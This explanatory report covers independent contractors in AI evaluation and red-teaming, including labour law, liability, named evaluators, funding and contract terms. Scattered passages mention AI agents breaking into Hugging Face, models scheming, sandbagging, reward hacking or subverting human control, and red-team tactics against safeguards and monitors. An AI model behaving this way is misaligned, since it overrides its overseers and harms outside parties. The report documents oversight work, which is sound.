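# Independent contractors in AI evaluation and red-teaming: who does the work, on what terms, and who is liable

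## What is contracted AI evaluation, and who counts as an independent contractor?

Contracted AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people its developer does not employ. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run safety tests with their own staff and also bring in nonprofit and commercial organisations, scientists with rare expertise, and workers who find tasks through online labour platforms. A tester's legal status as an employee or an independent contractor (a person or firm that works for another under a contract for services) largely determines whether the tester has a right to a minimum wage, insurance against injury at work and protection from reprisals. It also affects who pays when the tester makes a costly mistake.

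### Evaluation and red-teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of subject experts to work through biological scenarios of their own from beginning to end, using a "helpful-only" version of the model that answers even harmful requests. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to competent work.

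Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the word to the U.S. military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games and called them red because the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for attacks on their own side's systems. Early in the development of its models, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and had them judge whether the chatbot's replies were harmful. Skilled red-teamers use subtler methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, mentions conversations that wear down a model's limits over many turns, and a chemist's knowledge of alternative notations for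 a compound that a safeguard might miss.

Evaluation and red-teaming overlap. A red-team exercise with fixed tasks and a scoring scheme is also an evaluation of the model's safeguards, and Gillespie and colleagues describe the boundary as unsettled. OpenAI, however, distinguishes its expert panels from red-teaming on the ground that the panels assess ability while red-teamers attack specific safeguards. The work also differs in practice, since a red-teamer may have to pose as a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then read what the model produces.

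### Why developers use outsiders

The most obvious reason to hire outside evaluators is their expertise. A biosecurity specialist may notice that a harmless-looking answer about a pathogen also has a dangerous use, and a professional hacker can judge whether a model's success in a security exercise would carry over to a real attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, hiring outside experts also spares a developer the cost of large standing teams in every field of risk. Outside evaluators also add capacity, especially in the weeks of intensive testing before a release, and a range of languages and nationalities that few companies could match with their own staff. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

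Independence is another reason to use outside evaluators. A developer that tests its own product has a stake in the result, and OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for outside assessment. Outsiders can check the developer's work or apply their own methods. For example, when OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method and changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

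A contracted tester's independence from the developer can be limited. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors and does not make payment depend on the results, but it reviews and approves what they publish. Even a tester who takes no fee depends on the developer for access. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR.

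Gillespie and colleagues suggest that companies outsource to save money and avoid an employer's obligations. In their account, companies gain access to experts without employing them, and sometimes reward them with prestige or free use of the model instead of wages. They say companies also move routine red-teaming to data-work vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections. Their essay, which they say is not based on a particular empirical study, does not measure how common this is. A company can easily want both expertise and cheaper labour from the same contract.

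### Three contracts, and testing without one

A developer can contract directly with an individual, such as a virologist or a linguist, who does the testing personally and reports back. OpenAI recruits many such people through its Red Teaming Network. However, membership does not establish the form of contract, because the network includes research institutions and civil society organisations as well as individual experts (OpenAI, 2025).

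An online labour platform, a data-work company or a staffing agency may also act as an intermediary between developer and tester. The developer then contracts with the intermediary, which contracts separately with the worker. The worker may be an independent contractor of the platform or an employee of the agency, and may never learn whose model they are testing. Gillespie and colleagues point out that this chain makes labour protections harder to assert, because the company that wants the work is not the one that pays the worker.

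When a developer contracts with an evaluation organisation, a nonprofit or company that tests models with its own staff, the organisation is the independent contractor. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all tested OpenAI's models. The organisation's testers are ordinarily its employees, with a salary and the usual insurance, even though the developer treats them as outsiders.

Plenty of testing happens without such a contract. Hackers, academics and ordinary users probe public products on their own initiative, usually under the same terms of use as any other customer. Volunteer events are similar. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to draw harmful content from large language models, using access that the organisers had to negotiate with the companies. Bug bounties, which are public offers of a reward for reporting a flaw, give outsiders published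 terms to rely on but not a job. People who test without an agreement have no client who owes them a fee and, more seriously, may not have permission to test.

### How the law tells an employee from a contractor

Neither the contract's label nor the tax form decides whether a worker is an independent contractor. In *S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), the California Supreme Court held that the label the parties choose is "not dispositive", a passage that appears in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3704. Existence of “Employee” Status Disputed* (2025), the state's official jury instruction on the point. According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*, a California worker who signs an agreement as an "independent contractor" and receives a Form 1099, the form for contractors' income, may still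 be an employee. OpenAI's published contract excerpts call the outside tester "Supplier", but that word does not change the status of an individual tester who works as staff do.

Control usually matters most. Under the California jury instruction, the most important factor is whether the hirer had the right to control how the person did the work, not just to specify the result. The right counts even if the hirer never used it. Suppose a developer asks a virologist for a written opinion, by the end of the month, on whether a model could help a beginner grow a virus. She chooses her scenarios, hours and method, so the developer has specified only the result. If the developer instead puts her on a daily shift for a year, writes her prompts, supplies the laptop, pays by the hour and can dismiss her at any moment without a reason, she looks much more like an employee, even if the contract is worded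 exactly the same.

California courts allow a hirer to inspect a contractor's work, make suggestions and order changes without becoming an employer. A clause that lets either side end the arrangement at will does not by itself make the worker an employee, although the California Supreme Court has called the hirer's power to dismiss without cause perhaps the strongest evidence of control. The Judicial Council therefore tells jurors to weigh the whole relationship rather than simply count factors.

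The same tester can be an employee under one law and an independent contractor under another. The control test began in accident cases, where courts asked whether the hirer had directed the details of the work closely enough to be liable for the harm. Minimum-wage and insurance laws have a different purpose, and legislators and courts have given them other tests. For most wage and benefit claims, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves three conditions, known as the ABC test. In an accident case, the injured person must prove employment. A platform worker in California could therefore win an overtime claim as an employee, while a stranger injured by the same worker could fail to prove that the worker was an employee.

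Federal wage law uses a third test, based on whether the worker depends economically on the hirer or is really in business for themselves. On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule, effective 22 January 2027, that makes control over the work and the chance of profit or loss the two core factors. Actual practice counts for more than what the contract would allow in theory. *Rethinking the 1099* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule does not displace state law and that judges need not defer to the Department's reading of the statute.

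### What follows from the status

According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the federal Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage and overtime pay for employees but does not apply to independent contractors. California's rules on minimum pay, overtime, meal periods and rest breaks also exclude them. A contractor whose client pays late, or pays too little for the hours a test took, has to rely on the contract.

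The gap in insurance may cost contractors more. Employees who are injured or fall ill through their work can claim workers' compensation, and those who lose their job can usually claim unemployment benefit. Contractors are entitled to neither, as Axios' *Biden administration revamps gig worker rule* (2024) noted in describing the federal position. In California they are also generally ineligible for state disability and paid family leave benefits. These exclusions apply only to workers who are correctly classified. A worker is misclassified when treated as an independent contractor despite being an employee under the law. Misclassified workers in California may still qualify for the benefits and can take a claim to the state's labour agencies.

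Contractor status affects safety most directly through retaliation. California's labour laws against retaliation protect employees but not independent contractors, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Worker Resources*. This is only a general rule, because whistleblower statutes can define the protected group more widely or more narrowly. But a contractor who gets no more assignments after reporting an unwelcome finding starts from a weaker position than an employee who loses a job for the same report.

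When a tester's mistake harms a third person, that person may want the tester to be an employee. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the liable party did nothing wrong. In North Carolina, to hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence, the injured person must show that the employment existed, that the negligence occurred in the course of it, and that the employee was doing the employer's business at the time (Crenshaw, *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?*). California has the same basic rule, and employees there remain liable for their own wrongful conduct even when the employer is also liable (Judicial Council of California, *California Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility*, 2023). But a hirer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, though there are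 exceptions.

### Four people test one model

In a hypothetical example, four people test a California developer's model a few weeks before its release. One of the developer's employees runs a set of red-team attacks. A virologist, engaged directly for a fixed fee, writes an opinion on the model's biological knowledge. A platform worker, working from home one task at a time, tries to get the model to produce violent content. An employee of an evaluation nonprofit measures how well the model completes long software tasks without help. The table gives the position of each, assuming that the virologist and the nonprofit are genuine independent contractors.

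| Tester | Legal tie to the developer | Employer, who owes wages and insurance | Who else answers for the tester's negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Employment contract | The developer | The developer |
| Hired virologist | Contract for services | None | As a rule, nobody |
| Platform worker | Usually indirect, through the platform | None, or whichever company the law treats as employer | Depends mainly on who has the right to control the work |
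| Nonprofit's employee | Indirect, through the nonprofit's agreement | The nonprofit | The nonprofit; as a rule, not the developer |

Suppose each of them mistakenly leaves the model connected to the open internet, and it wrecks a stranger's database. If the employee was negligent, the database owner can sue both the employee and the developer. The owner may be able to sue only the virologist in her case, and she can pay only what her savings or insurance cover. The nonprofit is liable for its own employee's negligence, but that helps the owner only as far as the nonprofit can pay. In each case the developer may still be liable for its own carelessness, such as providing an unsafe test setup, but the owner would have to prove that claim separately.

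The platform worker is the hardest of the four to classify. El Cronista's *Employee or independent contractor?* (2026) reports an example attached to the new federal rule, in which a delivery driver who can refuse orders without penalty and work for rival apps may be a contractor, while one whom the platform punishes for refusals may be an employee. A red-teamer who can freely decline tasks resembles the first driver, while one who loses access after declining a batch of disturbing prompts resembles the second.

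Even the nonprofit employee's position can change if she moves into the developer's office and takes daily direction there while the nonprofit continues to pay her. California courts recognise that one employer may lend a worker to another. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3706. Special Employment*, the borrower's control over the worker then helps decide which employer is liable for the worker's acts.

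## Who tests frontier models from outside the developer?

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says few of them can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. As a result, the same organisations work with several developers. Hired experts, platform workers and people who compete for prizes also test models, but much less is public about them.

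### Nonprofit evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has studied whether an agent might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. According to CNBC (2026), METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

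Most outside testing needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model tests between March 2023 and September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with a developer. METR did the other three without any company's involvement, and all three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that outsiders can download and run themselves.

METR has also moved from testing models to checking what developers conclude about them. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents internally, and investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2026, METR staff began working with employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level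 access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members. METR has agreed to run two assessments at OpenAI, on alignment and monitoring, during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Developers have used them to align models such as Claude 4, according to Transluce, and governments have used them too. Transluce staff agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. They will review the company's internal evaluations of deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the review will examine how well those evaluations capture the behaviour they are meant to catch.

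SecureBio, which specialises in biology, tests whether a model could help someone cause biological harm and whether the safeguards would prevent it. A model's training data may have included the test questions, which would inflate its score, so SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares the model's performance on it with its performance on the others. SecureBio has assessed models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

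SecureBio says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have each cited its tests in a model card or a risk framework. A developer can run another organisation's test with its own staff, so these citations don't show that all five hired SecureBio.

### Companies that test models

Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. It raised money from investors, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, it reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, and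 gave the first to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will ask whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

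The change of legal form does not affect Apollo's position as a contractor, but Apollo now has shareholders and a commercial tool for monitoring AI agents. It has said that its priority customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so some of the companies it evaluates could also become its customers.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the fourth organisation named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo, METR and Transluce. Its researchers will analyse models during training to help find faults and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. That makes the job closer to technical consulting than to an outside audit.

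Irregular tests models' ability to attack computer systems and has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It was Anthropic's partner in the evaluations that accidentally reached three real organisations' systems in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* attributes the accident to a misunderstanding about internet access.

The consulting group Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's tasks include evaluating models, testing them adversarially and checking whether they behave as intended. Accenture is far larger than any of the specialist evaluators. Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round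 in August.

### Experts, platform workers and competitors

Some outside testers are individual experts, such as those in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and its expert panels. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, which is more people than METR has on its whole staff. But their engagements can be very short, so the number of people is a poor measure of the amount of work.

Platform and agency workers are harder to count. Data-work companies such as Scale AI recruit large numbers of people to write, label and check material for AI developers, and red-teaming is only one of the tasks. A crowd worker may write training examples one week and attack a model the next, so even a full count of crowd workers would not give the number of red-teamers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers.

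The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards for prize money, and developers offer bug bounties. Participants choose their own tasks within the sponsor's rules, and a contestant may spend a month on an attack and earn nothing.

Evaluation organisations use individual contractors too. METR used two employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face attack, CNBC reported. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit that tests models for developers, also engages both employees and independent contractors, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Someone who tests a developer's model for a nonprofit may therefore have no employer and be linked to the developer only through two contracts, their own with the nonprofit and the nonprofit's with the developer.

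### The outside testers in two system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on the work of at least four outside testers. Irregular, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cyber capabilities. Apollo tested it for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

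An Anthropic system card from February 2026 has sections on external testing by AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs. These sections appear among the company's own checks for misbehaviour, such as reward hacking and overly independent action.

The two cards together describe seven pieces of outside testing by five organisations, two of them government bodies. AISI and Apollo appear in both cards. These figures are minimums because they count only testers with their own section. SecureBio, for example, also assessed GPT-5.5 before its release and published its own report, so at least five outside organisations tested that model.

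The number of organisations that tested a model reveals little about who did the work. The heading "External Evaluations for Cyber Capabilities - Irregular" does not show how many testers there were, what they were paid or what their employment status was. NPR found that system cards can also give little detail about how testers reached their results. Evaluators' own announcements and press reports are more useful for headcounts. They show, for example, that METR placed a team of six at Anthropic and that Apollo planned a team of six for OpenAI.

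### Government institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in fields that matter to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI does similar work in the United States. Both organizations and their staff work for their governments, not as contractors to the companies whose models they test, so a developer that dislikes a result can't withhold a fee.

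The developer still controls access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI and CAISI test models before release because companies allow them to. With GPT-5.5, AISI could not verify the final configuration of the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with an earlier weakness and its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this, but the public had to take the company's word for it. A government institute doesn't face the commercial pressure that a contractor does, but it may see less of a model than a contractor whose agreement provides deep access.

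Governments also hire evaluation organisations as contractors. The European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium led by FAR.AI and including SecureBio to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract, after one from CAISI. METR has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and AISI is one of its funders.

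An evaluator can work for both regulators and the companies they regulate. SecureBio is developing biological threat evaluations to support the EU's AI Act while also assessing models for companies that the Act regulates. This overlap is hard to avoid because the field has so few specialists, but it gives a public client good reason to ask which developers have paid its contractor.

### Who pays the evaluators

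METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. It is funded mainly by foundations and individuals. In August 2026, CNBC reports, it announced about $71 million in commitments it had received over the previous six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years. They show that an evaluator can raise large sums without charging the companies it tests, at least if it is as well known as METR.

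Other organisations have made different choices:

| Tester | Who pays for the testing | What the tested developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Access and free use of its models |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | Transluce, except for computing costs | Computing, devices and workspace |
| SecureBio | The developer in some engagements, not in others | Access, and sometimes its costs |
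| FAR.AI | For-profit developers, at market rates where practical | A fee, within a cap on such income |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic | A fee and employee-like access |
| Contest entrant or bounty hunter | The sponsor, if the entry qualifies | Published rules and a possible reward |

The argument against developers paying their evaluators is that publishing a damaging result may cost an evaluator future contracts, even if its current fee is safe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman warned that evaluators who depend on the large developers for revenue could end up approving whatever they see. He has a stake in this, since Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators. Both men argue from incentives, and in CNBC's account neither cites an evaluator that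 softened a report.

A common safeguard is to promise that the fee won't depend on the findings. OpenAI says this of all its third-party assessors, and SecureBio accepts work only on these terms. The promise protects the evaluator's pay for the current job, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. SecureBio also discloses in each public report whether it received funding, which lets readers judge the risk but doesn't remove it.

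Somebody has to fund outside testing. When Anthropic hired Faculty, it said it would pay directly because the work was important and urgent, though it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. For now, the alternative is often charity. FAR.AI objects to this on principle because it believes a nonprofit that tests a rich company's product for free is subsidising the company, so it charges for-profit developers market rates where it can. It also limits income from them to 10% of its annual revenue.

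FAR.AI's cap on revenue from developers directly addresses the argument from repeat business, because it would lose at most a tenth of its revenue if every developer stopped hiring it. But for each dollar it earns from developers, it has to raise at least nine elsewhere. If every evaluator followed this rule, the testing that developers pay for could grow only as fast as donations, grants and public contracts.

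METR refuses fees but still depends on developers for access and computing power, and it has personal ties to them as well. It disclosed in one report that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might rule out most of the people who can do the job.

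A large consultancy may have a different conflict of interest, because it can profit from a developer's success through work unrelated to testing. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has so much other business that it hardly depends on one testing contract, whereas a small nonprofit may depend too much on a developer's goodwill. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's tools, as NPR noted, so it has a commercial interest in the reputation of the models that Faculty tests.

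Prizes reverse the usual incentive because bounty hunters earn money by finding flaws and have no reason to be gentle. Prizes are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor way to show that a model is safe. An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize was too small to attract good attackers.

With pooled funding, an evaluator's report would not depend on a fee from a single developer. The AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners contributed, already does this on a modest scale. It began in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about a seventh of what METR alone raised in commitments in six months of 2026. The fund also pays for safety research in general, so only part of the money is available for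 evaluations.

A larger pool would still leave developers free to choose their testers. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews. An evaluator with generous donors can afford to publish an unwelcome finding, but it cannot make the developer invite it back. To prevent developers from dropping evaluators over their findings, someone else would have to assign the evaluators as well as pay them.

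## What do developers and evaluation organisations agree in their contracts?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs permission to access its systems, and that permission comes with a contract. The contract covers what the evaluator will test, what it may see, who will do the work and for how long, and how much the evaluator may tell the public. There are no uniform rules for these contracts, and NPR describes the power dynamic between evaluators and AI companies as "lopsided".

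Most of these contracts are private, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. In October and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several evaluation organisations announced the main terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. These announcements are weaker evidence than contract wording because a company summarising its own contract can leave out an exception.

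### Confidentiality

OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the published excerpts, confidential information means anything about the company's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work. The definition also covers whatever the tester produces and the terms of the agreement. A tester's findings are therefore confidential from the start, and the tester needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers which restrictions the agreement contains.

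The definition excludes information that is already public, that the tester can show it had beforehand, or that a third party rightfully supplied. A tester that brings its own test questions can therefore keep using them elsewhere, but an unreleased model's answers to those questions are confidential.

The tester must take reasonable steps to prevent leaks and may use confidential information only to perform the services for OpenAI. The limit on use matters most to an organisation that works for several developers. Read literally, it bars a tester who finds a weakness in an unreleased OpenAI model from using that knowledge to design a better test for an Anthropic model.

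These duties require security measures. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to approved devices, controls which programs can run on its computers, and lets researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use. At Anthropic, METR also separates its embedded team from its other staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

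Another of OpenAI's excerpts, apparently from an agreement with researchers, is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duties end two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. Researchers can publish noncommercial work based on the public version of a model without OpenAI's written approval. They can also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception doesn't cover a tester who volunteers a warning to a regulator, who has to rely on whistleblower law instead.

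### Approval before publication

OpenAI's publication clause lets testers make noncommercial use of their results in research, teaching and academic papers. Testers need advance permission to reveal confidential information, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as published doesn't limit refusals to those two grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond.

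The rules are strictest for unreleased models. OpenAI treats a model as non-public if it hasn't released that version by the evaluator's proposed publication date. For example, an evaluator might find in May that an early version of a model deceives users, and OpenAI might then retrain the model and release an improved version in July. The finding would still be confidential in August, because OpenAI never released the May version.

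Findings about early versions of a model can be important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

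Outside evaluators have published some of their work on OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI has the power of approval. METR and Irregular published assessments of GPT-5 after OpenAI's review, and Apollo published one of o1, an earlier model. Evaluators given confidential material can also publish criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public documents and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. Unwelcome findings can therefore reach the public, but these examples don't show how often developers have blocked them, because outsiders never see a report that a developer refuses to approve.

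Developers also want time to respond. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is easy to justify if the report describes a working method for defeating a safeguard, since early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the evaluator has found that the company's monitoring is poor or that a published safety claim is wrong, because the public may need that finding more before the problem is fixed than after.

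### Scope, access and time

In 2025, OpenAI by default gave testers access to models that were public or ready for release. It gave them more access when an evaluation required it. For example, some testers could use versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to retain data from the tests, which helps an evaluator keep its questions secret.

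OpenAI widened the possible scope of outside assessments in September 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, assessors can examine OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use), its most important safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misaligned behaviour. Several assessments could run in parallel for weeks or months. OpenAI and the assessors must agree on the scope in advance, and OpenAI will give access in proportion to the task, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits.

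Apollo Research favours basing the scope of an evaluation on the developer's own safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify these claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI follows this design and restates the pilot's four questions about subversion as claims, for example that training did not reward the models for subverting human control. Apollo will assess the claims in two stages.

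Claims of this kind give the evaluator a definite question and make it hard for the developer to shift the evaluation to a different one. But an evaluator who finds a danger unrelated to any of the claims may have no right to the data needed to investigate it. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI gives the evaluator more freedom. OpenAI has limited it to a single training run, but within that run METR would set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This freedom also supports METR's status as an independent contractor under California's control test.

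Too little time can make good access less useful. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI initially allowed the outside investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from another safety nonprofit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' reliance on tools they distrusted suggests that three people were too few for the job, though they may have worked on it for more than the six days they spent on site.

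### Money, staff and conflicts of interest

Payment varies even among evaluators of the same developer. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work, while the nonprofits it has discussed pilots with would use their own money, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. OpenAI offers its testers a fee, free use of its models, or both.

The developer may also have a say in who does the work. Each of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will read its unreleased research, but it could also use this power to keep out a researcher who has criticised it, and "confidentiality" is broad enough to cover many refusals. It would be easier to detect when a developer excludes critics if it had to give reasons for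 each refusal.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. On that view, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic makes it a questionable choice of evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

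OpenAI's announcement of the four agreements includes protocols for embedded assessments, which also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually prevents someone, for a set time, from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Without one, an evaluator could review a team's work in December and apply for a job on that team in January. The pool of experts is small, so a long period would have serious drawbacks. A researcher who spends four months at each of three developers might then be able to work only for another evaluator.

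### The embedded agreements of 2026

The embedded agreements began as public promises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged the same day that its evaluators would have "employee-like access".

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish in the negotiations that followed, because they feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets. An anonymous source familiar with the discussions said the main obstacle to agreement was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. Another anonymous source said Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks. Anthropic's final terms with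 METR are consistent with both accounts.

Anthropic announced those terms on 15 October as part of a three-tier system. It described its arrangements with evaluators other than METR as early and more limited. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November, each on different terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that all four organisations can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

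| Agreement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | A narrow investigation, currently of one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier: METR, six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, with listed exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
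| OpenAI and Apollo: six people, four months | Material and approved employees relevant to four claims | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence |
| OpenAI and Transluce: six weeks, no fee | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and METR: two planned assessments | For the alignment assessment, model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | After redaction of confidential information |
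| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

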